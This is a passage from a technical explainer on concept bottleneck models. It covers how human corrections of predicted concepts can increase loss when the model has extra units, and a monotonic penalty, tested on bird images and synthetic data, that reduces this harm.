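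The model has one extra unit, but the unit does not store the fluid directly. It stores whether the *predicted* spur and the fluid have the same value (both present or both absent) or different values. The head combines this with the predicted spur to work out the fluid, and it always gets the fluid right. Now take a knee with a spur that the model has missed, and no fluid:

| | Spur value | Extra unit | Fluid inferred by the head | Score (true score: 1) |
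|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | Absent | Same | Absent | 0 |
| After correction | Present | Same | Present | 11 |

The radiologist's correction is right, but the extra unit still reflects the old spur value, so the head now infers fluid that isn't there. Over all knees, the mean squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. Yet the extra unit is only 0.08 bits out of 1 short of sufficiency.

The theorem does not rule out the full-replacement loss. In this example, a model that fully minimized that loss would store the fluid directly, so the correction would do no harm. Espinosa Zarlenga had also called his conditions necessary, not sufficient. But a trained network satisfies them only approximately, and the example shows that corrections can do harm even when the approximation is close.

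Partial corrections can still make the model worse, because the full-replacement loss does not train for them. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on birds using 80 different sets of 50 concepts, drawn from the 312 original attributes with their per-image labels. They corrected each model's concepts in the same 512 random orders. Without the full-replacement term, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With the term, it lowered the loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the model was still worse at some point than with no corrections.

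The harm behind that percentage was small on average. Verghese and colleagues counted any increase in loss above 0.00000001 as harm, and the largest increase along the way averaged only 0.0054. On a logarithmic loss, this is like lowering the probability of the correct species from 80% to about 79.6%. These are averages over all test photographs, however, so the loss on some individual photographs could have risen much more.

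The experiment also used a weight of 1 on the full-replacement term, while Espinosa Zarlenga had selected 5 or 10 through a search. A larger weight might reduce the harm on birds. In Verghese and colleagues' synthetic experiments, which included weights up to 1,000, raising the weight mainly reduced the harm from correcting all the concepts, and correcting only some of them still did harm.

Both kinds of harm were greater when the concept set left more of the label unexplained. This makes sense because a head that lacks important concepts has to rely more on the extra units, which may have adapted to the predictor's mistakes. Even with a complete set, correcting only one of two related concepts can cause problems, because the head may then receive a combination that never occurred in training.

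### A penalty on each harmful step

Verghese and colleagues' remedy is to penalize any single correction that increases the loss. Suppose someone has already corrected the concepts in *S* and now corrects concept *i*. With $\ell_S$ as the task loss for one image after the corrections in *S*, the monotonic penalty is

$$L_{\text{mono}}=\mathbb E\Big[\max\big(\ell_{S\cup\{i\}}-\ell_S,\;0\big)\Big]$$

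If the next correction lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.45, the penalty is zero. If it raises the loss to 0.58, the penalty is 0.08. If no step had a penalty, corrections would never raise the model's loss, whatever their order.

There are far too many possible steps to check them all, so the method samples five for each batch of images:

1. Choose at random how many concepts someone has already corrected, from none to all but one.
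2. Put the concepts in random order and correct that many from the start of the list.
3. Compute the loss, correct the next concept, and compute the loss again.
4. Add any increase to the training loss, multiplied by a weight $\lambda_{\text{mono}}$.

The penalty updates the head and the extra units but not the concept predictions. Otherwise, the model could avoid harmful steps by changing its concept predictions, possibly making them less accurate.

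Developers also need the full-replacement term. If a head ignored the concepts, no correction would change its answer, so its monotonic penalty would be zero. Training can also lower the penalty by raising the loss *before* a correction, which would make the uncorrected model worse. Only the ordinary task loss counteracts this.

The table compares bird models trained with the full-replacement term alone and with both terms, using a weight of 100 on the monotonic penalty.

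| | Full-replacement term | Both terms |
|---|---|---|
| Largest average harm partway | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Orders with a harmful point | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Task accuracy without corrections | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Concept error (mean squared) | 0.156 | 0.146 |

The penalty cut the largest harm by 93% and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Concept error was lower than with the full-replacement term alone, but still above the 0.141 of a model with neither term. A likely reason is that a head trained on true concepts gives them more weight, so the task loss has a stronger effect on the concept predictions.

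The models in the synthetic experiments had between 2 and 15 hidden concepts but only five annotated ones, so Verghese and colleagues could check all 120 possible orders of correcting the annotated concepts. Without either term, 84% of the orders caused harm at some point. Adding the monotonic penalty to the full-replacement term reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. The penalty alone was less effective than the full-replacement term at preventing harm once all the concepts had been corrected.

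About half of the orders on birds still include a harmful point, though the harm is now very small on average. The method also trains on random orders, while a radiologist would probably start with the findings that look wrong or matter most. Some of the sampled combinations may be impossible in reality, and training on them uses effort that could go to more likely ones. Verghese and colleagues suggest sampling plausible combinations and realistic orders instead.

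The real-image evidence comes from one dataset and a simple model, with linear layers on top of a frozen image network. The corrections were always the recorded labels, so the experiments did not test what happens when the person correcting the model is mistaken. Before relying on partial corrections, a developer should measure the loss after one, two and three corrections, made in the order users are likely to make them. The developer should check both the average loss and the number of cases that get worse.
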